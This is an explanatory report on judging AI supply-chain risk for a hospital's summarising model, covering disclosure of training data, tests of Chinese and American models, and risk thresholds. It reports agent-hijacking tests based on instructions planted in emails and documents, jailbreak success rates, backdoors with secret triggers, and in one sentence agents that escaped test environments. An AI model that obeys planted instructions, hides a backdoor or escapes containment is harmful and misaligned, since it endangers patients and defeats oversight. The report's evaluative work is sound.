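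Training data is different because suppliers have reasons to keep it secret. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their data and model lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a June policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A list of sources can also help people who want to sue the developer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, although the court had held that training on the books was fair use. A developer that disclosed pirated books in its own data would take a serious risk.

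Buyers have put little pressure on suppliers to change, and those who want to don't have an agreed list of what to demand. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7's elements can't serve as a minimum because none is mandatory and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended. They propose two remedies that would run in parallel:

- **An agreed minimum.** Industry, government and civil society would settle on a short list of facts about each model and dataset. Suppliers would have to enter missing facts as "known unknowns". The memo's model law allows 540 days to finish the list and 180 more to write it into contract rules.
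- **A duty to know.** Until then, contracts would require suppliers to keep an inventory of their components, assess new threats against it and answer customers' questions. They would not have to hand the inventory over.

The second is more useful to a hospital now. It lets a supplier protect its trade secrets while answering a narrow question, such as whether a product contains anything derived from a particular model. But Friedman and Leiserson admit that the customer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. They suggest that contract law and penalties for false claims would deter lying.

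### Asking for more than "has an AIBOM"

Requiring an AIBOM would rule out almost nothing, since the hospital could generate one for nearly any public model. Requiring a minimum score would not help much, because the scores fall in a narrow range and placeholder text can fill a field.

Requiring particular facts would make a real difference, but even a modest rule requiring a licence and a declared dataset would exclude about 68% of the 97,940 models that Erfan and colleagues studied. The hospital can be more demanding with a supplier it pays. It could require the small firm to give the hash of the exact base model, list the data used for fine-tuning, and write "unknown" for anything the firm doesn't know. The contract could also set a deadline for answering questions about newly discovered threats.

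Staff should then test at least one of the firm's statements, for instance by comparing the summariser's weights with those of the parent model the firm named. If the firm named the wrong parent, staff have good reason to doubt the rest of the record.

The firm probably can't say what went into the base model's training data, because the original developer may never have disclosed it. An honest record would list the training data as "unknown", and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that.

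## Whether a supplier's country or ownership predicts how its models behave

When a developer won't say what went into a base model, a buyer may use the developer's country or ownership as a proxy for how the model behaves. Evaluators can measure some of that behaviour directly, and most of their published comparisons by country concern Chinese open-weight models.

Arguments about these models often run together four risks that call for different responses:

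| Risk | What could happen at the hospital | Does it remain when the hospital runs the weights itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | A referral letter contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them | Yes, and any filters around the developer's online service are missing |
| Political slant | The model repeats a government's version of a disputed event, or refuses to discuss it | Yes, if it comes from training, but not if it comes from a filter on the developer's website |
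| Deliberate backdoor | The developer trained the model to leave out allergies when it sees a secret phrase | Yes, if the developer planted it before release |
| Data sent to a foreign server | Patient records pass through the developer's machines | No, because a file of weights can't send anything |

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek's own app stores users' data in China. That is a good reason to keep patient records out of the app, but it doesn't apply to running DeepSeek's weights on a hospital computer. The software around the weights could still leak data, and so could an AI agent with internet access if someone tricked it into sending records out.

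### What the American government's tests found

The main public evaluations come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

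One test measured agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions, NIST reported. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI's later evaluations covered different ground:

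| Published | Model | Hijacking | Malicious requests | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times the American rate | Complied with 94% under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | DeepSeek models echoed party narratives at four times the American rate |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot | Not reported | Not reported | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
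| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | No successful hijacking by public attacks | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop working exploits | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot | Not reported | Safeguards did not stop offensive hacking tasks | Not reported |

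A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The Kimi K3 entry comes from a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The most recent hijacking result, from July 2026, is very different from the one for DeepSeek. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model worked as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contained malicious instructions. The evaluators started with 31 public attacks and tested each model with the ones that had worked best against it in trial scenarios. None of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

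CAISI then used a program that repeatedly generated new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence about hijacking in general.

The evaluators asked GLM-5.2 for help with 30 hacking tasks whose harmful purpose was obvious. It refused most of them, even when they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it attempted all ten exploit-development tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

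These two kinds of safeguard protect different people. The hospital needs a model that resists hijacking because outsiders write many of the letters in its records. Its staff are unlikely to ask for malware, so a model that readily helps hackers mainly endangers others. Strict refusals can even hinder a buyer, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The controls were still weak a month after the release. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work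 for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits that of Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), who judged the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro to be brittle in *Security Stress Test*. Both results concern misuse by the person giving the instructions, so they don't overturn the finding that GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks.

### Slant depends on the language

Country probably predicts political slant better than it predicts the other risks, because Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The 2025 evaluation tested the models with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. iHLS reports that DeepSeek's answers reflected party narratives in both languages, and BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports a fourfold difference from American models.

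CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows why the language of the test matters. CAISI found the model as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese, much less censored in English, and less still in Spanish and Arabic. An English-speaking buyer who tested it only in English would miss most of the censorship, but might never encounter it either. CAISI had expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi, so the Kimi percentages can't be compared with the 2025 figures for DeepSeek.

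The slant would be serious in a model that teaches history or summarises the news, but it would rarely affect a discharge letter. It could still matter in technical work, because a model might do a job worse when the prompt mentions a subject its developer disfavours.

### Insecure code for Tibet

In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and several Western models 50 coding tasks, using 121 combinations of words to vary the description of who the code was for. It ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. CrowdStrike tested R1's raw weights rather than DeepSeek's online service, so its findings would also apply to someone running the model on their own computer.

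R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In many of these refusals, it had first planned a full answer in its reasoning. The Western models almost always wrote the code.

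At first sight this looks like sabotage, but there are several other explanations:

- **Side effects of political training.** CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line gave it negative associations with certain words, and that these spoiled unrelated work. Other researchers have seen the reverse, with training on insecure code making a model's answers worse on unrelated subjects.
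- **Uneven training data.** The code that R1 learned from may simply have been worse where it mentioned Tibet.
- **The rest of the prompt.** The Tibet example also added an industrial control system. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported earlier figures from CrowdStrike, in which R1's code for industrial control systems was flawed 22.8% of the time with no customer named. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Tibet itself accounts for only about half of the increase.
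- **Chance.** With 121 combinations to choose from, the most striking example will usually overstate the true effect.

The *Post* also reported a flaw rate of 42.1% when the named customer was the Islamic State group. Many governments besides China's oppose that group, so the pattern may arise because the model is less helpful to any customer it has learned to classify as bad.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, and R1 is now an old model. Until someone repeats the test on current models, the result is best read as a sign that politically loaded words can lower the quality of a model's work. It is not good evidence that DeepSeek intended this.

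A buyer could run a smaller version of the test on any model. Suppose the flaw rate is *p*₁ with one wording and *p*₂ with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the buyer needs roughly

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent results for each wording, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For 19% and 27.2%, that is about 414 programs of each kind. The hospital could do the same with summaries, changing only a patient's name, birthplace or religion and checking whether the model leaves out more.

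### Country, or the way the test was set up?

The models in the government's comparisons differ in more than nationality. For the July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added protection, which is how a company that downloads them would get them. It ran the American models with the filters their developers provide for public use. This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between GLM-5.2 on its own machines and an American online service. It is weak evidence about the effect of a developer's nationality, because an American open-weight model without outside filters might also have done badly.

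Other tests suggest it might. In January 2025 the network company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to test several leading models with 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with all 50, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model, complied with 26%.

That November, Cisco tested eight open-weight models from China, the United States and France, using attacks spread over a whole conversation. The success rate ranged from about 26% against a small version of Google's Gemma to about 93% against Mistral Large 2, a French model that a rule against Chinese suppliers would have allowed. The Chinese models fell in between.

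Ignoring instructions is not limited to Chinese models either. The security firm Irregular found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 did so repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

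American chatbots have also shown political slant. In May 2025 Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. This is a confirmed case of deliberate tampering at a supplier, but the change was to the instructions of an online service, so it would not have affected a copy of the weights on a customer's own machine.

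No developer, in China or anywhere else, is publicly known to have sabotaged the weights it released.

### From test results to exclusion

BABL AI reports that when the DeepSeek evaluation came out, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which has an interest in promoting American AI. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and the finding (CAISI, 2026) that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper to run than a comparable American model.

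These results provide a reasonable argument for a ban. Thorough testing is expensive, and most buyers can't do it. New versions also arrive quickly: GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2. If models from one country usually have weaker safeguards, excluding them all avoids many bad ones without the expense of testing. Buyers in most markets use reputation this way, and the approach would have served AI buyers fairly well in September 2025.

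Buyers could instead apply the same tests to every supplier and accept or reject each model version on its results. A hospital could refuse any model that public hijacking attacks can take over. On CAISI's results, that rule would have excluded DeepSeek R1-0528 and let GLM-5.2 go on to harder tests. It would also exclude a vulnerable American or French model, which a ban on Chinese suppliers would not. An evaluator could publish its results so that each hospital would not have to repeat the tests. For hijacking, refusals and slant, testing seems clearly better than judging suppliers by country, provided that somebody tests the exact version and set-up that the buyer will use.

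The reply is much weaker for deliberate backdoors. Like the hospital's own clean tests, these evaluations could easily miss a secret trigger, so GLM-5.2's good results and R1-0528's bad ones are hardly any evidence of whether either model has a backdoor. A developer that wanted to hide a backdoor would have no reason to make its model easy to hijack as well.

Supporters of a ban on these grounds have to base their case on Chinese law, which can compel a company to help the state, and on what the Chinese government might gain. That case is stronger for a defence ministry than for a hospital whose summariser has no internet connection. The published test scores do little to strengthen or weaken it.

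## How much remaining risk is acceptable and who decides

Evidence helps people estimate how likely a component is to cause harm, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A defence ministry could reasonably reject a model that a hospital accepts, even if both have read the same test results.

### An official who signs

In American federal agencies, a senior official decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes into use, the official receives a plan of its safeguards, an assessment of how well they work, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official then grants or refuses an "authorization to operate", sometimes with conditions or an expiry date. By granting it, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which applies this process to the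 Pentagon's AI, tells the owners of AI systems to set security objectives as early as possible, because the systems' missions vary so much.

This method puts the decision with someone who knows what the system is for, and nobody can later claim that the risk was overlooked. However, how much risk that person accepts then depends on what they can get in trouble for. An official whose superiors punish breaches but not delays will probably demand too much evidence. The Pentagon is now discouraging delays. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said in a speech that barriers to testing and authorization now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also wanted monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, which would give officials a reason to sign sooner on the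 same evidence.

### A fixed rule

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) leaves less to judgement. At Level 1, a contractor must meet all 15 basic requirements and cannot promise to fix a gap later, according to the DoD CIO's *About CMMC*. A Level 2 contractor may leave some of the 110 requirements unmet for up to 180 days.

Fixed rules treat suppliers alike and are hard to relax when a deadline is close. They work best when they are easy to follow and check. For example, the hospital could ban file formats that run code, since most popular models now come in a safer format. A rule that no model may have more than a one in a million chance of containing a backdoor would be useless, because nobody can measure that chance.

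### Weighing the cost of the next safeguard

Under a cost-benefit test, an organisation adds a safeguard if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. British safety law is stricter and requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

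A simple formula covers both tests. The organisation should add the safeguard if

*C* ≤ *g* × *p* × *L*,

where *C* is its yearly cost, *p* is the yearly chance that it prevents a serious loss, and *L* is the size of that loss. In a cost-benefit test, *g* is 1. Under ALARP, *g* is larger, and it usually rises with the seriousness of the risk, but the law sets no exact value.

Suppose a second summarising model would cost the hospital $60,000 a year and have a 0.2% chance each year of preventing a $20 million disaster. The expected saving is $40,000 a year, so the hospital would reject the second model under a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP with *g* = 3, it would have to spend up to $120,000 a year, so it would buy the model.

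The hospital doesn't know *p* for a hidden backdoor, but it can work out how large *p* must be to justify the expense. That threshold is *C* ÷ (*g* × *L*), or 0.3% under the cost-benefit test and 0.1% under ALARP. Staff then only have to judge whether the real chance is above or below the threshold, which is still partly guesswork but easier than estimating *p* directly.

Britain's safety regulator also treats some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. For members of the public, its guideline limit is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and it regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Such limits work well for factories and railways, which have long accident records, but nobody has comparable records for backdoored models.

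### An argument that others can challenge

An assurance case is a document that makes a claim about a system, divides it into smaller claims and links each of them to evidence. Reviewers then look for gaps. The hospital's case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How a reviewer might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely omits an allergy in ordinary use | 3,000 clean tests | The records came from one ward, or the testers missed some omissions |
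| Doctors catch most omissions | A trial in which staff deliberately removed allergies from some summaries | The doctors knew about the trial, and will check less carefully after six months |
| An attacker cannot use the model to steal records | No internet connection, and plain-text output | Another machine on the same network has a connection |
| Patients are no worse off than without the model | A comparison with doctors who read only the full record | The comparison leaves out deliberate attacks |

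The last claim contains the threshold. Writing it down lets a reviewer object to the standard as well as the evidence. It also makes the hospital compare the model with current practice, where tired doctors miss allergies too.

The main danger is that people write the case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe. The hospital should therefore ask someone with no stake in the summariser to look for flaws in the case, and give them enough time to do it properly.

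### Congress asks for a balance

Section 1513 of the 2026 American defence act, which ordered the Pentagon to develop an AI security framework, combines several of these methods. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks that would arise if someone stole or tampered with the technology. It covers model weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate models.

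The most capable systems, which are likely to interest attackers most, get priority. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that given to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. Requirements should fit each contractor's task, so a company that only hosts a model need not do everything that the model's developer must.

The Secretary must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. But Congress didn't say how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies, so two officials could both follow the law carefully and reach opposite conclusions. The department should be able to examine such trade-offs openly where feasible.

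Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They quote a January memo in which Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, cybersecurity is one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth also wants AI "employed securely". Both readings could be right, because the Pentagon and Congress could agree that security matters but disagree about how long to wait for it.

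The priority given to highly capable systems could also lead the department to focus on the wrong ones. A small model that helps to choose military targets could do more harm after tampering than a highly capable one that drafts memos. Another section of the act, 1533, has a similar problem. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer users.

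### What the Pentagon has produced so far

No framework under Section 1513 appears to be public as of early December 2026. *AI Framework for CMMC*, from Elevate Consult, a firm that advises contractors, describes the framework as still in development. The act required a progress report to Congress by 16 June but set no deadline for the framework, according to *CMMC for AI?*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

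On 13 July the Pentagon suspended part of the framework's intended foundation, the phase of CMMC that would have introduced mandatory outside assessments in November. For now, contractors assess themselves, and government staff check a few of them.

In *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Harper (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard" and that "compliance doesn't equal security". A consultation drew over 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many responses came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. The assessors, who stand to lose business, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. The question is fair whatever their motive, and Davies admitted that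 the department had not resolved it.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. Contractors could wait years for the AI version of CMMC, since CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and its first phase started only in November 2025.

A separate Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026) explains in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that each part of the department must set risk requirements for each use of AI and check before deployment that its safeguards are sufficient. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. The instruction is useful, but it lets whoever runs the project set the threshold for acceptable risk.

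A Senate bill from October would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose who can access their models' weights, confirm their information every 90 days, and report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The officials who sign off would have more recent evidence, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

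The joint international guidance leaves even more to each organisation, which sets its own priorities. The NCSC-NZ edition only lists factors to consider, such as how sensitive the data is, who owns or influences the supplier, and which technical threats the organisation faces. This flexibility makes sense for advice meant to suit both a village school and a national bank, but a careless organisation could call almost any risk acceptable and still claim to have followed the guidance.

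### What a warning is worth

A hospital that sets its own threshold needs to know how seriously to take a scanner's alarm. In the Malspark scan of Hugging Face, five of 3,273,389 repositories were malicious. Imagine a scanner that catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 3,273 clean models, so the chance that a flagged model is malicious is

5 ÷ (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15%,

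or about one in 656. The scanner is very accurate, but malicious models are so rare that false alarms swamp the real ones.

The share of alarms that are real depends on which models are scanned. All five malicious repositories were among the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories. If the same scanner checked only GGUF repositories, it would flag about 226 clean ones, and 2.2% of its alarms would be real.

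Whether 0.15% is high enough to act on depends on the consequences. The summariser could cause a loss of $20 million, so a 0.15% chance comes to an expected loss of about $30,000. If choosing another model takes $5,000 of staff time, the hospital should reject the flagged one without finding out whether the alarm was real. For a tool that drafts the staff newsletter and could do at most $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is about $150, and a quick second look would be more sensible than choosing another model.

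A hub couldn't simply delete every flagged model, but the scanner would still reduce the number people have to inspect from 3.27 million to about 3,278. At half an hour each, one person could finish in about 41 working weeks.

### Why five is only a minimum

The example assumes that the five malicious models Malspark found are the only ones, but Malspark looked only for particular tricks. If its methods catch a fraction *s* of all malicious models, the true number is about 5 ÷ *s*, which is 50 if *s* is 10% and 500 if *s* is 1%. Nobody knows *s*, so the count gives a minimum but no maximum.

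If there were 500 malicious models and the hypothetical scanner still caught only five, it would pass the other 495. A model that passed would then have about a one in 6,600 chance of being malicious. That might be acceptable for the newsletter, but it is a poor basis for letting a model prescribe drugs.

Small risks also add up across components. The reference stack of open-source projects in the first section depends on 11,508 packages. If each package independently had a one in a million chance per year of a malicious release, the chance of at least one would be about 1.1%. If each had a one in 100,000 chance, it would be about 11%. A risk that looks negligible for one package may therefore be too high for the whole system, so the hospital should set its threshold for the system first.

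### Illustrative criteria for the hospital

The criteria below are illustrative and do not come from any standard. The hospital first asks what an attacker in full control of the model could do, and the answer determines which column applies. Each column adds criteria to those in the column before it.

| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Drafting the staff newsletter | Summaries that a doctor reads beside the full record | Output that goes straight into prescribing |
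| **Worst likely result** | Embarrassment | Harm to a patient if the doctor misses an error | Harm to many patients before anyone notices |
| **Origin** | A known publisher, and a saved hash of the approved file | The exact base model, and a list of the fine-tuning data | Signed records of each step after the base model |
| **Examination** | A weight-only format, a malware scan and a template check | 3,000 tests on the hospital's own records with no serious omission, and a backdoor scan | Independent testers, who repeat their work at every update |
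| **Supplier** | No contract needed | A contract with a deadline for reporting problems | A second supplier ready to take over |
| **Containment** | No patient data, and no power to run commands | No internet connection, and read-only access to one record at a time | A separate program that checks every order against allergies and dose limits |
| **Who decides** | The team's manager | The head of security and a senior doctor | The chief executive, after outsiders have challenged an assurance case |

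Even the newsletter tool needs a malware scan, because malware can attack the computer whatever the model is for.

As the second view showed, the summariser could pass 3,000 tests without a failure and still produce up to about 200 bad summaries a year. If doctors catch 95% of those, they would miss up to ten a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many allergies the same doctors miss without the summariser, so the hospital should measure that before it decides.

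This approach doesn't work when the stakes are high, because the hospital would need an impractical number of tests to rule out rare failures and could still miss a secret trigger. The hospital therefore needs the separate checking program. If it can't build one that covers the worst outcomes, it should have a doctor review the model's output before anything is prescribed.

No column requires complete records of the base model's training data, because almost every model would fail that requirement. The hospital should document that gap and rely on containment to limit the harm. If other evidence is missing, staff can move the model to a lower-stakes use, as long as they also remove the access that made the stakes high.

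### Who pays when the judgement is wrong

If a bad summary harms a patient, the hospital may owe the patient compensation. The small firm that tuned the model may owe the hospital money, but its contract could limit the amount. The developer of the base model will probably pay nothing, since open-weight licences usually offer no warranty.

This gives each of them a different threshold. Suppose the firm could run an extra check for $10,000 that would reliably prevent the $20 million loss. For everyone together, the check is worth the money if the chance of that loss is above 0.05%. If the firm's liability is limited to $100,000, the check is worth it to the firm only if the chance is above 10%, which is 200 times as high. An honest firm might therefore skip the check. The hospital could pay for the check itself or negotiate a higher limit. But a small firm would go bankrupt long before it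 paid $20 million, so a higher limit helps only if the firm has insurance.

American defence contractors can also be sued under the False Claims Act if they falsely certify compliance to the government. Throughout 2025, according to Freshfields, the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity requirements without investing enough to understand and meet them. This gives suppliers a strong reason to be careful about what they sign. But the law penalises false statements, so a supplier that truthfully wrote "unknown" beside a poisoned dataset would not owe anything under it.

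A government has reasons to be stricter than any single buyer. If 500 hospitals used the same base model, each might accept a small chance of losing its summariser for a week, but the government would have to consider all 500 losing theirs at once. Governments also worry about theft, as Section 1513 shows, while a hospital running an open-weight model loses nothing if somebody copies the weights.

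As Hegseth's memo shows, a government can also accept more risk if it thinks a rival will gain from any delay. That may be a reasonable judgement for a military system, but it would be a bad reason to rush a patient summariser into use, since the hospital has no rival that would gain from a delay.

The people who would be hurt rarely help decide how much risk is acceptable. A cost-benefit test can make this worse, because large savings for the hospital can outweigh a serious risk to a few patients. A limit on the risk to any one person, like the British regulator's, gives those patients some protection. The hospital could also put patients' representatives on the panel that reviews its assurance case and let them object to the risk threshold before anyone signs off.
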